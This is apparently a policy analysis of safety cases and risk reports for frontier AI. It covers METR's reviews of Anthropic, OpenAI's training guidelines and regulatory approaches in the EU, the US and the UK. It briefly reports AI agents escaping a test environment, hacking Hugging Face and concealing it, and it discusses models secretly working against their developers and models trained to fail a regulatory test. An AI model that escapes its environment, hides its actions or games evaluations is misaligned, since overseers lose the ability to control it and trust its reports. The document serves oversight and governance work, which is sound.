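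METR reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

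So the reviewers accepted the conclusion while doubting much of the argument for it. This matters because models will improve until limited capability no longer supports the conclusion, which would then depend entirely on the rest of the argument. The review was "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

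Outside reviewers have since gained better access. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices and company laptops, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In November, METR used a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data to examine another section, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk from the July models was low. METR also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

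Readers can't fully check that judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers explain that they could share their main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of following the argument. METR was at least allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and how much they mattered.

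### From release to training

OpenAI has moved the decision from deployment to training. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, say developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

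The shift happened because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. During training it runs code and may try to escape its test environment, and staff often use new models internally before release. OpenAI's earlier governance framework, published in May to explain the company's compliance with new laws (OpenAI, 2026), applied to models it had deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A safety case written just before release would come too late for risks that arise in training.

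A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review process in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. After the training team writes its case, someone else looks for weaknesses in it and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. If staff don't respond to a priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run when a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines a case.

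The dissent report closely resembles a risk case, and it addresses Leveson's criticism better than a second sympathetic review would. The individual vetoes also help, since one leader with doubts can stop a run without persuading the others. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company plans to give its internal oversight bodies access to the cases and let auditors check them. It also plans to consider safety when it assesses the leaders responsible for training. OpenAI was still introducing the process when it published the guidelines.

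Such a process needs staff who can disagree without fearing for their jobs. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute, and the three don't say that OpenAI dismissed them for criticising a safety case. Still, a dissent report is worth little if its author expects to be punished for it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites the dismissals as evidence that companies should not do so. The leading American companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors, who could reduce the reliance on self-policing.

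METR has also tried writing risk assessments itself, without waiting for a company's draft. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. An outside assessor has less reason than a company to defend the system, but still depends on the company for information.

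### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that safety cases deserve so much effort. He argues that if very powerful AI arrives within about four years, companies are unlikely to have safety cases that give high assurance. Such a case would require security strong enough to keep the most capable states from stealing a model, and good evidence that the model is not secretly working against the company. He expects companies to achieve neither in time, and he doubts that a company unable to write such a case would voluntarily slow down.

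His other objection resembles Leveson's. He thinks researchers will reason worse if they are asked to write a safety case, because they will have to argue that the model is safe. He prefers risk reports, which set out the evidence of danger and estimate the risk even when it is high. A company that intends to go ahead despite a high risk can still write an honest risk report, but it can't honestly argue that the system is safe enough.

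Defenders can reply that developers should gather evidence for a safety case throughout development. A team that lists hazards before training and records results as they come in has less to defend than one that must justify a finished product. Clymer says thinking about safety cases improved his reasoning because it made him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur among millions of users.

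This reply only partly answers the worry about reasoning. Starting early makes it easier to act on bad news, but the authors still know which conclusion their employer hopes for, so the company still needs a dissent report or an outside reviewer. The reply does not address the timing. METR's October review fits Greenblatt's forecast, since Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment even though it has published more of its reasoning than most companies. Anthropic's choice of format also fits his advice, since it publishes a risk report that calls the risk "low" and lists reasons why that might be wrong.

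## Using safety cases in regulation

A government could use safety cases in two ways. It could require developers to submit one whenever they deploy a frontier model, without giving officials any power to penalise them or stop the release. Or it could impose a legal duty to manage severe risks and use the safety case to judge whether a developer has met that duty.

Buhl and colleagues suggest submission without enforcement as an interim measure. Officials would learn how the leading companies assess risk, which would help them write standards for other developers. They would also get practice at reviewing safety cases before any decisions depended on their reviews, and the government could add enforcement powers if evidence emerged that future models posed a serious risk. Until then, an official who found a flaw in a safety case could object but do little else, so developers would have less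 reason to write careful cases.

A legal duty to produce a safety case usually comes with licensing. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before the operator can build or run anything. Buhl and colleagues mention liability as an alternative. After an accident, the authorities could use the safety case to judge whether the developer had been negligent in releasing the model. They would not need a large staff to review safety cases before every release, but a review after the accident would come too late to prevent a catastrophe that kills thousands. Developers might also write less frankly if they expected a court to read the document.

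### One requirement written two ways

Suppose a government wants to stop new models from helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. A fixed rule might require developers to test each model against a named practice network before release and, if the model breaks in, to add listed safeguards. A duty would instead require them to show that the model, with its safeguards, poses no unacceptable risk of a serious cyberattack. The developer would choose the tests and explain why they were enough.

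The fixed rule could have gone out of date within a year. If officials had written it in early 2026 around the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended network, no model would have triggered it until April. By December, the best models were breaking into the institute's hardest network. The original test could no longer distinguish a moderately capable model from a much more dangerous one, so the rule would have required the same safeguards for both. Under the duty, a competent reviewer would have rejected any argument that still relied on the old test.

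A fixed rule also gives developers no reason to invent better safeguards than the ones on the list, and it makes officials responsible for knowing what works, although developers have more information, money and expertise. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) supports putting responsibility on developers for a similar reason. The committee, made up of British parliamentarians, complains that powerful AI developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. The committee was writing mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress, but its reasoning applies at least as well to catastrophic risks.

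A fixed rule is better in other respects. Anyone can read it, two inspectors should reach the same result, and a developer can tell in advance whether it will pass. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders can't easily see whether the regulator was too lenient. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions and submit to audits. A safety case requirement usually costs the developer more to meet than a fixed rule, although a badly written rule can also waste money on useless precautions. A rule costs the regulator a lot to write and update but little to check, while every safety case needs its own review.

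Developers could game either the rule or the duty. Under the rule, a developer could train its model to fail on the named network without making it less capable elsewhere. Under the duty, it could submit a weak case and hope that the reviewer misses the flaw. Suppose that reviewers wrongly accept 20% of inadequate cases and that a rejected developer can reword its case and try again. If each review is independent, the chance of acceptance within three attempts is 49%. A regulator should therefore keep the rejected versions and ask what has changed in the system or the evidence.

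Buhl and colleagues are also unsure which approach is more open to regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence one rule than a series of reviews. But reviews depend on judgement, which leaves more room for favours. Officials who never have to specify good practice themselves may also come to rely on the industry's account of it.

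### Whether the conditions hold in late 2026

Neither approach is better in every industry. Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases where good rules are hard to specify and change, where developers know much more than regulators, where the risk is high, and where the law covers only a few companies, which can afford the cost. In 2024 they thought frontier AI probably met most of these conditions, and described high risk as "possible".

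Good rules are still hard to specify. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) describes the problem as an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. But some rules are easy to write, such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a ban on punishing whistleblowers, and these don't become obsolete when models improve.

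Laws are also slow to change. The Labour Party promised binding regulation for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. By October 2026 the Labour government had introduced no such law, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). However, Parliament can leave technical details to a regulator, which can revise them much faster than Parliament can amend an Act. The slowness of legislation is therefore a stronger objection to writing tests into law than to using fixed tests.

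Developers still know more than regulators, and Buhl and colleagues infer from this that developers should identify adequate safeguards. But a regulator who knows less is also less able to notice what a safety case leaves out. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence, described in the previous section, show how much a company can keep from the public even when it cooperates with reviewers. Developers' greater knowledge is therefore a good reason to have them write the safety case, but only if the regulator can demand the underlying evidence.

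The evidence of high risk has grown. Rough describes how, in summer 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. In November the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, though this was "highly uncertain". The MP Byrne (2026) records in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Burnham read this to a committee of MPs and added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Better detection could explain some of the increase. METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low, so the case for treating the risk as high rests on serious incidents that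 have already happened and on forecasts of worse ones.

Developers at the very frontier are still few and rich, but this is less true of those behind it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that Chinese developers are increasingly releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release, and most of the firms making the best models are outside British jurisdiction. A law that covered only the most advanced models would keep the number of safety cases manageable, but it would miss older models that were still dangerous.

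### Turning proven practices into rules

Buhl and colleagues propose combining safety cases with fixed rules, which partly solves this problem. Developers at the frontier would write safety cases. As the frontier advanced, the regulator would turn the practices that had worked into fixed rules for later systems of similar capability. The regulator could also use fixed rules from the start for risks that experts understand well, and could require particular safeguards alongside a safety case.

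The first developer of a model that can find unknown software flaws might argue that vetting customers and monitoring their accounts keeps the risk acceptable. If the argument was sound, the regulator could require the same precautions from every later developer whose model had the same capability. Smaller companies would then not have to construct the argument themselves.

The regulator would have to decide when there was enough evidence that a practice worked. A year without a disaster is weak evidence, just as it is in a safety case, so the regulator would need to study near misses, including how often users got past the safeguards and how quickly staff noticed. A safeguard that works well for one developer may also not suit the next. For example, a company can monitor accounts only if it runs the model on its own servers. If the next developer to reach the same level wanted to publish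 its model's weights, the regulator would have to forbid the release or find a different safeguard. The mixture is therefore much more useful for models that stay under their developers' control.

### What a regulator needs first

A regulator must be able to receive safety cases and store them securely. A case about cyberattacks, for example, might show an attacker which requests get past a model's safeguards. The regulator also needs expert reviewers, and Buhl and colleagues think governments may have to pay higher salaries than usual to attract them from industry. The reviewers need access to the model and the power to demand information, because otherwise they can check only what the developer has chosen to include.

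Someone must also check the regulator. Buhl and colleagues suggest an appeals process or regular audits. Audits are more important for safety, because appeals would mostly correct decisions that were too strict. No developer will appeal against its own approval, even if the decision was too lenient, and few other people will have read the safety case.

Britain already has some of this in the AI Security Institute, which has the experts and tests models before release. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Nothing guarantees that it will get access to a new model, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

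In August 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, raised the further problem that outsiders cannot confirm that a company has deployed the same model it tested. A safety case covers a specified system, so even an update made in good faith could leave the deployed model outside the case's scope without the regulator knowing.

A regulator could partly solve this problem with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a model's files that changes if the files change. Testers would record the code, and inspectors would later compare it with one calculated on the company's servers. If the inspectors could trust the servers they were shown, a match would show that the underlying model was the same one that was tested. The company could still have changed the model's instructions, filters or monitoring, so a safety case that depends on these safeguards would need checks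 on them too.

For now, Buhl and colleagues advise governments to set up secure ways of receiving safety cases and to encourage companies to share them voluntarily. They also want governments to fund research and templates, and to help establish outside auditors and testers. They consider safety cases more suitable for enforcing the law if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, developers have agreed on basic good practice, and the regulator has competent reviewers. By December 2026, only the first condition was clearly met. Governments therefore have good reason to start collecting safety cases, but licensing models based on a safety case alone would be premature.

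### What current laws and policies require

Of the main measures now in place in Europe and the United States, only the EU's code of practice clearly calls for an argument that a particular model is safe enough.

| Measure | What developers provide | Argument that the system is safe enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A report on each of the most capable models | Yes, from companies that sign the code |
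| California's frontier AI law and similar laws in New York and Illinois | A safety framework and evidence about risks | No, the approach relies on disclosure |
| White House accord | Outside audits and internal controls | Only if the standards due in January ask for one |
| UK policy | Voluntary access for testing | No |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a company must write a model report, normally before the model goes on the market. The company must explain in the report why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold, which comes close to the argument and scope of a safety case. But the code is weaker than nuclear licensing because the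 company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and doesn't need official approval before release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 resembles the proposal to give regulators information without a power to block. According to Ziosi, the law leaves companies to design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. A company can comply without arguing that a given model is safe enough to release. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi sees the California law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy, and wants the state to strengthen its capacity to assess models.

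The governance framework that OpenAI published in May covers both California's law and the EU code. A company-wide document like this can describe how OpenAI assesses risk, but the EU code still requires a separate justification for each model.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies are due to have outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its controls even if no one has shown that the controls are sufficient. Whether the accord will involve anything like a safety case depends on what the January standards require companies to prove.

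Britain, where the nuclear industry pioneered safety cases, does not require them for frontier AI. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by October.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a stronger system, and its November report lists the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release" among ten gaps in the UK's framework. Other gaps include the lack of defined risk thresholds, independent verification and powers to halt deployment. Filling these four gaps would give Britain most of what it needs to license frontier models on the basis of safety cases: an objective, a safety case, an independent reviewer and the power to refuse a licence. The committee also says that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government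 accountable to Parliament, whereas the EU code leaves them to companies. One of its five suggested approaches is a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and a regulator could use safety cases to test whether they had met it.

The committee can only recommend such changes. Burnham responded to similar concerns on 30 November with four principles: human control of AI, transparency from developers, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Byrne, who chairs the committee, said these echo many of the principles in its report. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how well the companies manage risk. That would give reviewers better access, but the principles do not require developers to make the case that a model is safe before releasing it. Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency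 in 2027.
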